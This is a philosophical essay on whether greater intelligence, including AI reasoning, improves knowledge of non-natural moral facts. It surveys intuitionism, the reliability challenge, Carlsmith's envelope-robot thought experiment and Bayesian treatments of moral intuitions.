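# Whether greater intelligence improves access to non-natural moral facts

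## Moral facts, non-naturalism and three ways intelligence could help

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. If realism is correct, "slavery is wrong" would still be true in a society where everybody approved of slavery. Realists disagree about what kind of fact makes these claims true. Non-naturalist realists hold that moral facts lie outside everything the sciences study. If they are right, it is far from obvious that becoming more intelligent would help anyone learn what is right and wrong. The question has some practical importance because people already ask AI systems for moral advice, and those systems are becoming better reasoners.

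*Moral Realism* (Geoff Sayre-McCord, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) distinguishes realism's two main rivals by what they deny. Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims report facts at all; they think calling slavery wrong expresses an attitude towards it. Error theorists think people who make moral claims are trying to state facts but always fail, because the facts do not exist. Some philosophers also use "realism" more loosely, to include any view that some moral claims are true, even if human attitudes make them true. In this report, realism also requires moral facts to be independent of attitudes.

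### Natural and non-natural facts

When someone touches a hot stove, nerves fire, the hand hurts, and the person wants the pain to stop. These are natural facts, usually defined as facts of the kind that scientific methods reveal (*Moral Naturalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). Most people would add that the pain is bad, and moral realists disagree about what kind of fact this is.

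For a naturalist, the badness is itself a natural fact. Neil Sinhababu defends a simple version of this view in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*. He holds that goodness just is pleasure and badness just is displeasure, so anyone who attends to how the burn feels has already found what is bad about it. Richard Yetter Chappell, a non-naturalist, holds in *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* that a list of every descriptive property in the world would still leave out the fact that pain matters. On his view, the reason to pull a hand off a hot stove is the pain itself, which is natural, rather than some extra non-natural property, but the fact that pain is such a reason is non-natural.

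The classic argument for a further fact comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* of 1903. Someone who understands the words can sensibly ask, "I know this is pleasant, but is it good?", but not whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore concluded that goodness is a different property from pleasantness, and that the same test would rule out identifying goodness with any other natural property. But an open question about two words does not prove that they refer to two things. People who knew no chemistry could sensibly wonder whether water was H2O, even though it is. Chappell's less technical argument is that what matters seems so different in kind from what merely happens that explaining the first entirely in terms of the second looks hopeless.

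Many non-naturalists also accept that moral facts are causally inert, meaning that they have no effects on anything, including brains, computers and beliefs. A burn makes a person cry out, but the badness of the burn plays no part in causing the cry. For some philosophers this is true by definition, since they define natural properties as those with causal powers. Michael Ridge, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, traces a more substantial reason to Gilbert Harman. When a physicist believes that a proton has just crossed a cloud chamber, the best explanation of the belief usually includes the proton. When someone believes that an act is wrong, upbringing and psychology seem to explain the belief without reference to wrongness. Harman used this comparison to argue against believing in such facts, but a non-naturalist can accept the comparison and reject the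 conclusion. Rejecting the comparison itself would be hard to defend, because it would mean claiming that a non-natural fact has an effect somewhere between the light reaching the retina and the spoken judgment, and that a neuroscientific account that left it out would be incomplete.

Not every non-naturalist describes the matter this way. Ridge notes that on some ways of distinguishing natural from non-natural facts, moral facts could be non-natural and still help explain events. At the other extreme, the essay *The despair of normative realism bot* quotes Derek Parfit, who thought that irreducibly normative truths have "no ontological implications". He meant that they can be true without any moral property existing, in space and time or anywhere else. On this view, there is no moral property that could act on a brain.

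### Intelligence and goals

Intelligence here means skill at inference, prediction and solving problems. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses the term similarly, equating intelligence roughly with "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The definition used here deliberately leaves out moral insight, because a definition that required grasping moral truths would by itself settle whether intelligence improves access to them.

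An example that Bostrom borrows from Parfit shows how much Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out. A man cares about his future pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still plan flawlessly and be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom also allows that a highly intelligent agent might lack whatever faculty a full understanding of moral facts requires.

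Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Knowing that an act is wrong involves an agent's beliefs, but whether that knowledge motivates the agent depends on what it wants. So in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung allows for an AI that gives the best available answers to ethical questions but cares only about making paperclips. The orthogonality thesis could therefore be true whether or not a very intelligent system would know the moral truth.

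### Three ways intelligence could help

A more intelligent reasoner might do better on moral questions by drawing out what follows from moral premises it already holds, by finding factual errors, contradictions and biases, or by reaching correct basic premises. The moral standing of animals, meaning whether and how much their interests count, illustrates how these three ways differ.

The first way greater intelligence could help is by improving inference. If it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit, and hens in cramped cages suffer greatly for the small benefit of slightly cheaper eggs, then keeping hens this way is wrong. A person can accept these premises for years without drawing the conclusion. A stronger reasoner would draw it at once and go on to consider fish, shrimp and the field mice that die in a harvest, following chains of consequences too long for most people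 to follow. Even a very short premise can have wide implications. On Sinhababu's view, pleasure is good whoever feels it, so if an animal quite unlike a human being can feel pleasure, its pleasure is good too.

However, inference cannot supply the moral premises it starts from. Ridge, explaining Moore, considers the step from "drinking beer is pleasant" to "drinking beer is good". The step requires the further premise that whatever is pleasant is good, which is itself a moral claim. Sinhababu makes a matching point about reliability, that someone who reasons impeccably from false moral beliefs has no particular reason to expect to reach true ones.

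Correcting errors can also change a great deal. Whether a fish on a hook feels pain or merely reacts to damage is a question for biologists, and someone with the wrong answer may hold the wrong moral view because of it. Contradictions are common too. A person may say that animals do not count because they cannot reason, yet hold that newborn babies, who cannot reason either, count fully. People who enjoy eating meat also have a motive not to examine these questions closely. According to Sayre-McCord, some realists think that people largely share fundamental principles and that most moral disagreement comes from differences over non-moral facts. Others think that some disagreements go deeper, but attribute many of these to the distorting effects of emotion and self-interest. If the first group is right, intelligence could settle a large share of moral disputes without anyone discovering a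 new principle.

How much greater intelligence could settle depends on what happens after it exposes an error. A contradiction shows that at least one of the beliefs involved is false, but not which one. Someone with inconsistent views about animals and babies can resolve the inconsistency by granting that animals count morally or by denying that newborns do. Logic permits both, but almost everyone would reject the second because of another moral judgment they held before they noticed the contradiction.

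The remaining case is that of basic moral premises. These are claims about which natural features matter, and they do not rest on deeper moral claims. Chappell describes a person who wonders whether it is wrong to kill a happy chicken painlessly. The person knows all the relevant facts about chicken psychology, including how far a chicken's mind at one moment is connected with its mind at the next, but does not know whether such connections give a creature an interest in going on living. More experiments on chickens would not help, because the person lacks a basic moral premise.

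Rival premises of this kind can lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts. Perhaps only beings that can suffer or enjoy themselves have moral standing, or perhaps standing depends on the capacity to reason about right and wrong. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, applies both ideas to a machine. An AI that could reason morally but felt nothing would have standing if the criterion is rationality but not if it is sentience, and the reverse is true of a chicken. Each premise is internally consistent and fits every known fact about chickens and computers, so a reasoner with flawless logic and no false beliefs about nature could accept either one.

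Few people have reason to doubt that intelligence helps with inference and with correcting errors. It can do so even if moral facts cause nothing, because the validity of an argument doesn't depend on their causing anything, and questions such as whether fish feel pain can be studied by ordinary research. The dispute is mainly about whether intelligence helps people know basic moral premises. Non-naturalists usually say that people know these by intuition or by reason alone, and their critics ask why anyone's beliefs would match facts that played no part in producing them.

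In practice the boundary is not perfectly sharp. Chappell suggests that the person puzzled by the chicken could start from cases that seem settled, such as that adult humans have what matters in survival and embryos do not, and then ask whether the most coherent version of those concerns would extend to chickens. Answering that question takes inference and error correction. Chappell thinks the result may reasonably settle the matter from that person's own point of view, assuming he or she is not morally misguided in general. Someone whose concerns were misguided from the start could follow the same procedure and end up with a more coherent version of the same mistake.

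### If moral facts were natural, or depended on attitudes

Basic premises would be less of a difficulty if moral facts were natural facts. Ridge observes that a naturalist can "piggy back" on whatever explains our knowledge of ordinary things such as happiness or honesty. If badness is displeasure, for example, the moral standing of fish depends only on whether they feel displeasure and how much. An AI that was very good at neuroscience would be well placed to find out.

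We would still have to explain why badness is this natural property and not some other, which no brain scan could settle. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on pleasure and moral knowledge, divides this problem into a conceptual question, how a concept like goodness comes to pick out a feature of the world, and an empirical one, which feature it picks out. Both are hard, but they are the sort of question on which skill at inference and prediction normally helps, so a naturalist has fairly good grounds for expecting greater intelligence to bring greater moral knowledge.

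The outlook would also be good if moral truth depended on attitudes. Suppose that an act is right when people would approve of it if they were well informed and consistent. There would still be something to discover, namely what people would care about under those conditions, although this view is not realism in the sense defined above. A system that could predict how people would respond to new information and better arguments could then predict moral truths, including truths about hens. But if each reasoner's own attitudes fix what is right for that reasoner, an AI with unusual attitudes might know its own morality thoroughly and know ours only as an outside observer. If error theorists are right, a superb reasoner could discover at most that there are no moral facts.

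Inert non-natural facts are the hard case because neither of these routes is available. Such facts leave no traces that an instrument could detect, and they do not depend on anybody's attitudes, however well informed. For this reason, Carlsmith holds that the most pressing problems of moral knowledge arise for non-naturalism. An AI with a thousand times the data and computing power of its predecessor would have far more evidence about brains, behaviour and the consequences of actions, but on the face of it no more evidence about which of those things matter. If greater intelligence helps with basic premises at all, it has to help by thinking about them.

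## How intuition and reason are supposed to reach moral truths

Most non-naturalists hold that people can know basic moral premises just by thinking about them. A person has a moral intuition when a moral claim seems true to them on reflection and they haven't inferred it from other claims. Intuitionists believe that people know some moral truths this way, by understanding and considering them. Many intuitionists are also moral rationalists, who think reason alone, without observation, can reach basic moral truths.

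Samuel Clarke, an early intuitionist, argued in 1706 that some conduct is fitting and some is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics*, he thought that the difference would be apparent to all intelligent beings. This view, if true, would strongly support the hope that AI will understand morality. Later intuitionists worked out more detailed accounts, which give quite different grounds for expecting a more intelligent thinker to know more about morality.

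### Moore on what is good

G. E. Moore thought that people know what is good in itself by a kind of direct insight (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*). For example, he rejected the claim that pleasure is the only good, and in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he writes that his only valid reason for calling it untrue is his intuition that it is false. But he denies that the intuition makes the claim untrue or proves that it is. Two people could therefore consider the claim carefully and find opposite answers evident, and at least one of them would be wrong.

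A more intelligent thinker would still avoid some mistakes. Moore complained that people who are unclear about what "good" means think they have proved that something is good when they have proved something else, such as that people want it. Intelligence would help much more with questions about how to act. Moore held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, so someone who knows which things are good, and how good, only has to predict what each action would bring about. A city choosing between a clinic and a concert hall would need to know the value of health and of music, and then predict the effects of each building. A superb forecaster that knew the value of such things would know far better than any human what to do, but if it was wrong about their value, its forecasts would not reveal the mistake.

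### Truths that any competent adult can see

W. D. Ross thought Moore had left out most of morality. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) imagines that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. If producing good were the only duty, breaking the promise would be right. Ross thinks hardly anyone who reflects on the case will find that self-evident. He argues that a promise creates a prima facie duty, a consideration that settles what to do unless something weightier opposes it. He lists others, including duties to make up for past wrongs, return favours and avoid harming people.

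Ross considers these general principles self-evident to people who have reached "sufficient mental maturity" and have given them enough attention. Someone first sees that keeping one particular promise is right, then that keeping another is, and eventually grasps that promises are by nature binding. Ross compares this to learning from pairs of matches and pairs of balls that two and two make four.

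Ross denies, however, that we can be certain which duty wins in a particular case. Suppose someone breaks a promise to meet a friend because they stop to help at a road accident. Ross would approve, but he doesn't think even this judgment is certain. An act affects many people over a long time, and nobody can trace all the effects. Even someone who could trace them would have no principle for adding up the duties on each side. Ross compares the problem to judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others, where the overall verdict doesn't follow logically from the merits and faults.

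If Ross is right, highly intelligent people know no better than anyone else that promises bind. A more intelligent thinker would foresee more of an act's effects, and so would do its duty more often. It is less clear whether it would also weigh duties better. Ross credits the moral convictions of "the best people" to many generations of reflection, which have produced a delicate sense of moral distinctions. If that sense comes partly from considering many cases, a system that had considered millions might have more of it. But Ross's only test for a moral conviction is whether it survives reflection alongside other convictions, so people would have to judge how the system weighs duties by comparing it with how they weigh them.

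Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau also think that ordinary adults already know the core of morality, because some moral claims, which they call "moral fixed points", are true in virtue of the concepts involved. On this view, it is part of the concept of wrongness that slaughtering people for fun is wrong. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, object that the view wrongly implies that error theorists are conceptually deficient. Their objection has some force. An error theorist can apply the word "wrong" to the same cases as everyone else, and explain why slaughter seems wrong, before concluding that nothing really is. That doesn't look like misunderstanding a concept. Ingram, in *The Moral Fixed Points*, doubts more generally that any substantive moral claim is a conceptual truth.

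If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, a machine would only need to master the concept of wrongness to know the fixed points. It might also discover conceptual truths that people have missed, which are not always obvious. Many philosophers equated knowledge with justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a justified true belief about the time, but doesn't know it. Still, the fixed points concern cases that almost nobody disputes. Chappell's person who is puzzled about the chicken already agrees that slaughtering people for fun is wrong.

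### Accounts on which understanding comes in degrees

T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit start from reasons, meaning considerations that count in favour of believing or doing something. In Russell's examples, from a review of Scanlon's *Being Realistic About Reasons*, footprints at the water's edge are a reason to believe that someone walked there recently, and a good swimmer has a reason to save a drowning child. According to the abstract of Scanlon's Locke Lectures (2009), people can discover truths about reasons "by thinking carefully about reasons in the usual way". Parfit, for example, imagines a man who doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays, and holds that anyone who thinks about it can see that a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

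Everyone thinks about reasons, but some people do it more carefully than others, so this account implies that people can get better at it. It also suggests an argument for optimism about AI. Scanlon's reasons include evidence and logic as well as considerations for acting, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. A highly intelligent system must be very good at judging reasons for belief. If judging reasons for action takes the same ability, the system should be good at that too.

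The Tuesday man is also the obvious counterexample, since in Bostrom's telling he could plan flawlessly and still get this reason wrong. That shows that someone could have one skill without the other, though not that this would usually happen. A better reason for doubt is that people get feedback on only one of the two skills. A forecaster who misreads the evidence finds out when it rains, but someone who gives a promise too little weight gets no comparable correction.

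Robert Audi's account gives intelligence the largest role. He calls a truth self-evident if adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it, and if anyone who believes it on that basis knows it. In *Understanding, self-evidence, and justification*, Audi (2018) argues that adequate understanding has several dimensions and requires more than knowing what the sentence means. A child can follow the sentence "it is unjust to punish someone for a crime he did not commit" without having thought about a judge who could prevent a riot by jailing a scapegoat. This helps explain why, as Audi (2015) holds in *Intuition and Its Place in Ethics*, rational people can disagree even about what is self-evident.

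A mind that could consider far more cases at once might adequately understand claims that no human does. Perhaps the true principle about when a government may risk some citizens' lives to save others has forty exceptions. By Audi's definition, a thinker able to understand all forty could know the principle without any argument for it. The definition shows how a more intelligent thinker could have more moral knowledge even though moral facts have no causal effects, but it doesn't show that such principles exist.

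Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, thinks Audi is wrong that understanding a basic moral claim justifies believing it. If someone asked why you believe that pleasure is better than agony, "because I understand it" would be a strange answer. That answer might work for "bachelors are unmarried", which is true because of what the words mean. Stratton-Lake argues that basic moral claims are different, since Sidgwick and Moore both denied some principles about duty that they understood.

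He thinks that the intuition is what justifies the belief, and that an intuition is not itself a belief. For example, it still seems to him that there are more natural numbers than even numbers, although he knows that there are not. If he is right, deeper understanding can justify a basic moral belief only by changing how things seem to the thinker. A system could analyse a principle exhaustively and still have no reason to accept it if the principle never seemed true to it.

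### Intuitions as appearances

The natural objection is that a seeming is only a fact about the person who has it. If lying seems wrong to someone, it is not obvious why that should be evidence about anything besides their own mind.

Michael Huemer replies that every kind of inquiry relies on how things seem. In *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of *Ethical Intuitionism*, he uses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal. People correct the mistake with a ruler, but they trust the ruler because both lines seem to measure two inches, and because measuring seems more reliable than judging by eye. People also accept a valid argument because it seems valid, so a critic who rejected all appearances would have no basis for arguing. Huemer concludes that it is reasonable to assume that things are as they appear, including in morality, unless there are grounds for doubt.

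Huemer also denies that intuitions are just beliefs people already hold. He describes a doctor who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Even philosophers whose theories imply that the doctor should do this admit that it seems wrong.

Huemer's principle is a good answer to anyone who dismisses moral intuitions merely for being seemings, but it doesn't show that those intuitions are accurate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, people who accept the principle do not claim that appearances are guaranteed to be even generally reliable. Huemer grants that someone to whom the sky looked red would have some justification for believing that it was red. By the same reasoning, someone to whom it seemed, on reflection, that eating meat was fine would have some justification for believing that.

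Critics add that nobody can check a moral intuition except against other intuitions. Huemer answers that nobody can check memory in general without relying on memory, and that people can at least compare their intuitions with one another and with other people's. But people can check a particular memory by looking, for example by opening the drawer where they remember leaving their keys. Nobody can check a moral intuition this way. It is also unclear why anyone's intuitions would match the moral facts if those facts cause nothing.

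On Huemer's account, greater intelligence would help mainly with sorting intuitions. Some intuitions deserve more trust because they are clearer, more widely shared, simpler in content or less open to bias. Huemer recommends keeping as many as possible, weighted by how plausible they seem, while removing conflicts between them. This is a version of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts judgments and principles until they fit together. A better reasoner would do this faster and more thoroughly but would still keep misguided starting points, as could happen in Chappell's procedure for the chicken.

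### Sidgwick's four tests

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, proposed four tests for separating good intuitions from claims that only seem self-evident. A claim's terms must be clear and precise, it must still seem self-evident on careful reflection, it must be consistent with other self-evident claims, and equally reliable judges must not deny it. Sidgwick thought that ordinary moral rules generally fail these tests. For example, nearly everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but they disagree about whether that includes promises obtained by trickery.

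Abstract principles look more promising. One is that each person's good is equally important, an idea behind Sidgwick's principle of rational benevolence.

This principle is not very clear. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug that would give one patient forty more years of life and another patient two. If equal importance means that a given amount of good counts the same whoever receives it, the hospital should choose the first patient. If it means that each patient has an equal claim to be saved, the hospital should perhaps toss a coin. A defender of the principle has to choose between these readings, and the first is closer to what Sidgwick had in mind.

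In explaining the test of reflection, Sidgwick warns that strong feelings and frequent repetition can both make a claim seem self-evident when it isn't. He notes that people often see what is polite as quickly as they see what is right, although politeness is a matter of custom. Anyone raised in a modern democracy has heard many times that people are equal, so applying the test means setting that slogan aside and asking whether anything about a stranger's toothache makes it matter less than one's own. Many people can find nothing, so for them the principle that everyone's suffering matters equally passes the test, though they can't be sure that their upbringing isn't responsible.

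The principle is consistent with the common view that a mother may buy shoes for her daughter even if a stranger's child needs them more. The other child's good can be just as important while the mother has a special duty to her own child. The principle contradicts this view only if we add, with Moore, that everyone must always produce the most good. Without that addition, the principle can pass the consistency test, but it gives much less guidance about what to do.

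The hardest test for a seemingly self-evident principle is whether other people agree with it. Sidgwick argues that if another person denies something I believe, and I have no more reason to suspect an error in that person's mind than in my own, comparing the two judgments leaves me neutral for the time being. A slave owner who denies that slaves' good matters equally poses little problem, because his profits are a reason to suspect that he is mistaken. Ross is harder to dismiss. He denies that it is self-evidently right to give 1,001 units of good to a very bad man rather than 1,000 to a very good one, because he thinks people should receive good in proportion to merit. One could reply that his objection is about justice, not about how important the bad man's good is. But then the principle that everyone's good matters equally no longer settles who should get the benefit, which was much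 of its interest.

So the principle does better than the rule about promises, but it falls short of the highest certainty by Sidgwick's standard. A more intelligent thinker could apply the tests of clarity and consistency more thoroughly, because it could work through thousands of cases like the hospital's. It might also be better at tracing an intuition back to a habit or an interest.

Agreement depends on what others think, so no thinker can secure it alone. Someone who disagreed with a far better reasoner would have reason to suspect that they were wrong, provided the reasoner's ability extended to ethics. But if two equally able AIs disagreed about the principle, each would be in the same position as Sidgwick facing Ross.

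### Whether moral insight needs felt experience

Some moral knowledge may depend on something that intelligence doesn't supply. *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay by the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog, raises the worry that an AI unable to feel pleasure or pain might be unable to see that pleasure is desirable and pain undesirable. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. Such a person could learn that burns damage skin and make people scream, and that people will pay a lot to avoid them. If the person had also never suffered in any other way, they might still not adequately understand, in Audi's sense, the claim that pain is bad, and a higher IQ would not help.

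One reply is that those who lack an experience can learn about it from others, as a colour-blind person can learn that a tomato is red by asking someone. Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs trained on human writing to pick up many human intuitions, and notes that current models already classify pointless intense pain as bad. An AI could also draw on more testimony than any person, including from people who have given birth, passed kidney stones or lost a child. But testimony can pass on only what somebody has already noticed, so an AI could learn from it only as much as its informants know about how bad an experience is. Testimony would also help little with the experiences of an octopus, which can't describe them.

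Bentham's Bulldog also suggests building conscious AIs and having them do the moral reflection. That would require knowing how to make a machine that feels and how to tell whether it worked. If the machine had to feel agony to learn what is bad about it, someone would also have to decide to put it in agony.

Felt experience seems relevant to only part of morality. A thinker may not need to have felt pain to see that punishing an innocent person is unjust. Experience is also not enough by itself, since many people who knew what pain feels like have thought that the pain of animals or of their enemies did not matter.

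## How anyone could know facts that cause nothing

Someone who sees rain through the window believes it is raining because it is. On a dry day they would have believed something else. Moral facts that have no effects cannot shape anyone's beliefs in this way. The reliability challenge is the demand to explain why our moral beliefs would match such facts. Philosophers first developed this challenge for beliefs about numbers.

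### From numbers to morality

In 1973 Paul Benacerraf pointed out that numbers, if they exist independently of us, have no effects on anyone. He also favoured the causal theory of knowledge, on which people can know about something only if they are causally connected to it. Together these claims seem to imply that nobody knows any arithmetic.

Few philosophers now accept the argument in this form. The causal theory has trouble explaining knowledge of general truths, distant events and the future. Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, gives the example of watching a pot on a stove and knowing that the water will boil. The boiling hasn't happened yet, so it can't have caused the belief. Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, also notes that Alvin Goldman, who proposed the theory, meant it to cover only empirical knowledge.

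Hartry Field restated the problem without relying on any theory of knowledge. Lutz's *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology* quotes his comparison with a person whose beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are nearly all true, although nothing connects the person with the village. We would accept that such a case had occurred only as a last resort. Field grants that our mathematical beliefs are true and that we may have good reasons for them. But he thinks that if it seems impossible even in principle to explain why they match the facts, this tends to undermine them. The apparent impossibility would be an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief without showing it to be false.

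Field's challenge is about whether anyone could ever explain how our beliefs about facts that cause nothing could be reliable. As Clarke-Doane observes, people had good reason to trust their eyes long before they knew how eyes worked. But they would have had less reason to trust them if they had discovered that no explanation was possible.

David Enoch, himself a non-naturalist, applies the challenge to beliefs about what people ought to do in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). He argues that the strongest version of the challenge is to explain why these beliefs correlate with the independent truths. When two things match, one often explains the other. A map matches a coastline because a surveyor looked at the coastline. Realists can't say that our beliefs make the moral truths true, because they think these truths are independent of us. If the truths are also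 causally inert, they can't have produced the beliefs. Enoch concedes that an unexplained match on this scale "may just be too much to believe".

Schechter also thinks the match between moral beliefs and moral facts is far from perfect, which leaves less to explain. In his view, realists need only hold that people do significantly better than chance, and failing to explain this would count against their theory without refuting it. Sharon Street's evolutionary argument made the challenge famous, but he adds that it doesn't depend on evolution, because any scientific account of where moral beliefs came from would leave out non-natural facts.

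### A robot and an unopened envelope

Joe Carlsmith illustrates the problem with Rosie, a robot whose goal is to make her world as good as possible according to a scoring rule inside an envelope. She wakes up in a simulation, where its creator, Ed, tells her that the envelope is on his desk in the outside world. Nobody has ever opened it or knows what determined its contents. Rosie has intuitions about what the rule favours, but Ed chose them by phoning Angela Merkel and asking what reminded her of apple pie. Merkel's answers had to do with helium, so it seems to Rosie that a good world contains a lot of helium. In about a hundred years, Ed will open the envelope and tell her how well she has done.

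Carlsmith thinks that Rosie has no idea what the envelope says, because she would have had the same intuitions if it had said "maximise oxygen". Making her intuitions more coherent wouldn't help. If she noticed that she valued helium in balloons but not in tanks, she might decide that the difference was arbitrary and start to value both, but she would be no closer to knowing what the envelope says. Ignoring her intuitions and relying on logic would not get her much further, since "maximise helium" and "maximise oxygen" are equally consistent. She could also build a thousand other robots and ask for their opinions, but none of them would have seen inside the envelope either.

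A more intelligent Rosie would be better at producing helium. She would also see more quickly that Merkel's associations are no evidence about an envelope Merkel never opened. Greater intelligence could therefore help her recognize her ignorance without reducing it.

Rosie's intuitions could be evidence about what is in the envelope even if the envelope had no effect on them. In another version of the story, a witch throws a dart at the periodic table and hits helium. She then writes "maximise helium" in the envelope and makes Merkel associate helium with apple pie. The contents of the envelope still have no effect on Rosie, but her intuitions are now strong evidence about them, because the same throw of the dart determined both. A defender of moral knowledge could therefore accept that moral facts cause nothing, as long as something else connects them with our beliefs.

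Carlsmith argues that non-naturalists put all of us in Rosie's original position. Intuitionists can object that Rosie is trying to guess a hidden fact about an object, whereas a person who considers what agony is like may be able to understand why it is bad. If so, Rosie's story leaves out the ability that is supposed to give people moral knowledge. But the reliability challenge is partly about whether anyone has that ability.

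### What an intuition is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives Carlsmith's point a numerical form. To find how confident to be in a hypothesis after getting some evidence, one multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 rival moral views is correct, and a reasoner gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000. The reasoner has an intuition that supports one view, which holds that a hen's pain matters as much as a person's. But the reasoner's upbringing made this intuition 90% likely whether or not the view is correct. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the view's probability stays at 1 in 1,000. A million more intuitions of this kind would not change it, however much computing the reasoner did on them.

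If the intuition were 90% likely when the view was correct and 10% likely when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio would be 9. One such intuition would raise the view's probability from 0.1% to about 0.9%, and four independent ones would raise it to about 87%. Intuitions can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are more likely when the view they support is true.

Computing power could help in a different way, by ruling out the views that contradict themselves. If it ruled out 900, the chance of being correct would rise to 1 in 100 for each of the other 100, but it would not show which one was correct. Baker-Hytch, in *Debunking Arguments in Parallel*, gives a similar example of someone who flips a coin to decide whether each nearby galaxy has an odd or even number of stars. Using a machine to flip the coin more often would not make the answers more accurate.

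One objection is that these probabilities make no sense. Many philosophers think basic moral truths are necessary, so if pointless agony is bad, it could not have failed to be bad. Clarke-Doane points out that the objective probability of a necessary truth is presumably 1. On this view, there is no possible situation in which pointless agony is fine, so we cannot ask how likely our intuitions would be in that situation. If "probability" instead means how confident we are entitled to be, he thinks calling our reliability improbable assumes our beliefs are unjustified.

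But people can be uncertain about necessary truths. The billionth digit of pi could not have been different, yet someone who hasn't looked it up should give each digit a probability of about 10%. In Carlsmith's example, the person has a hunch that the digit is 9 from asking Merkel which digit reminds her of apple pie. This hunch should leave the probability at 10%. Topey (2021) replies to the objection about necessity similarly, by considering what is possible as far as we know.

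This reply makes the likelihood ratio meaningful, but it doesn't justify starting at 1 in 1,000. There are ten possible digits, but nobody knows how to count the possible moral views or why each should get the same probability. A realist may start out 95% confident that agony is bad, but an intuition with a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave that figure at 95%, however intelligent the realist is. To avoid this result, the realist needs some reason to think that people are more likely to have a moral intuition if it is true than if it is false.

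### Explanations through a third factor

In a third-factor explanation, something else explains both our moral beliefs and the moral facts, as the witch's dart explains both Rosie's intuitions and the rule in the envelope. Enoch suggests that survival connects the two. Natural selection favoured ancestors who thought well of things that helped them survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, such things tend to be good too, so the beliefs that evolution encouraged tend to be true. For example, food keeps children alive, which helps cause the belief that feeding them is good and also helps make feeding them good, so the goodness itself doesn't have to affect anyone's brain.

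Others use the same structure with a different connecting factor. Knut Olav Skarsaune starts from the claim that pleasure is usually good, and Erik Wielenberg from faculties such as reason. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Wielenberg cites wide agreement that if rights exist, any creature with certain cognitive faculties has them. A creature also needs such faculties to believe it has rights. So if rights exist, creatures that believe they have them will generally be correct.

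These explanations all rely on a moral premise. Enoch's depends on survival being good, the kind of claim the challenge calls into question. Carlsmith compares this to Rosie replying that her intuitions must be accurate because the envelope does favour whatever Merkel associates with apple pie. He agrees with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen that such explanations only replace the coincidence between our beliefs and the moral truth with another, that evolution happened to aim at something good. Enoch accepts that some luck remains, but argues that one coincidence is easier to believe than many. Carlsmith answers that one coincidence is enough to leave Rosie ignorant.

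Schechter thinks realists may use moral premises to explain how our moral beliefs come to be reliable, because the explanation doesn't have to convince someone who doubts all of those beliefs. Similarly, biologists explain why eyesight is reliable with biology they learned partly by using their eyes.

But the biologists' explanation could have shown that our eyes are unreliable. People discovered that each eye has a blind spot by relying on their eyes. Enoch's explanation is much less likely to reveal that our moral beliefs are unreliable, because creatures with quite different values could give one just like it. Intelligent bees, for example, might have evolved to believe that workers ought to kill their brothers for the good of the hive. They could say that the hive's success is good, that evolution favoured beliefs that promote it, and that their beliefs therefore tend to be true. Where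 the bees and humans disagree, at least one side is wrong, but neither can tell which from its own explanation.

Lutz distinguishes two objections to realism. One is that realism is a worse theory because it leaves the striking match between our moral beliefs and the moral facts unexplained. The other is that people have reason to doubt that they know any moral truths. A third-factor explanation answers the first objection, but it doesn't give people new evidence that they started from the right moral beliefs, so it would not help someone choose between the bees' values and ours.

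If Enoch's premise is true, greater intelligence could still improve on what evolution provided. He thinks a roughly reliable way of reasoning can become more accurate as people remove inconsistencies and draw analogies. Suppose evolution left people believing, correctly, that their own children's pain is bad and, incorrectly, that strangers' pain hardly matters. A careful thinker might notice that both pains feel the same and correct the mistake. But a thinker who held that kinship itself makes pain matter more could be just as consistent. Carlsmith makes a similar point about Rosie. If "oxygen" is written in the envelope, she is fairly close to the truth when she starts with helium, but she can't get from helium to oxygen by reflection.

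On Wielenberg's account, we should expect greater intelligence to improve moral knowledge less. The account supports the belief that reasoning creatures have rights, which people of ordinary intelligence already hold, but it gives a more intelligent thinker no information about the moral standing of hens.

Cutter suggests in *From Moral Realism to Axiarchism* that realists may do best to hold that nature has its basic features because those features are good, whether through God or through some basic tendency of the universe. Creatures with reliable moral faculties might then exist because their existence is good. This would explain why our moral beliefs match facts that don't cause them, which would otherwise be a coincidence. It might also give some reason to expect able reasoners to make moral progress. But anyone who doubts that the universe has purposes will find this explanation harder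 to believe than the coincidence.

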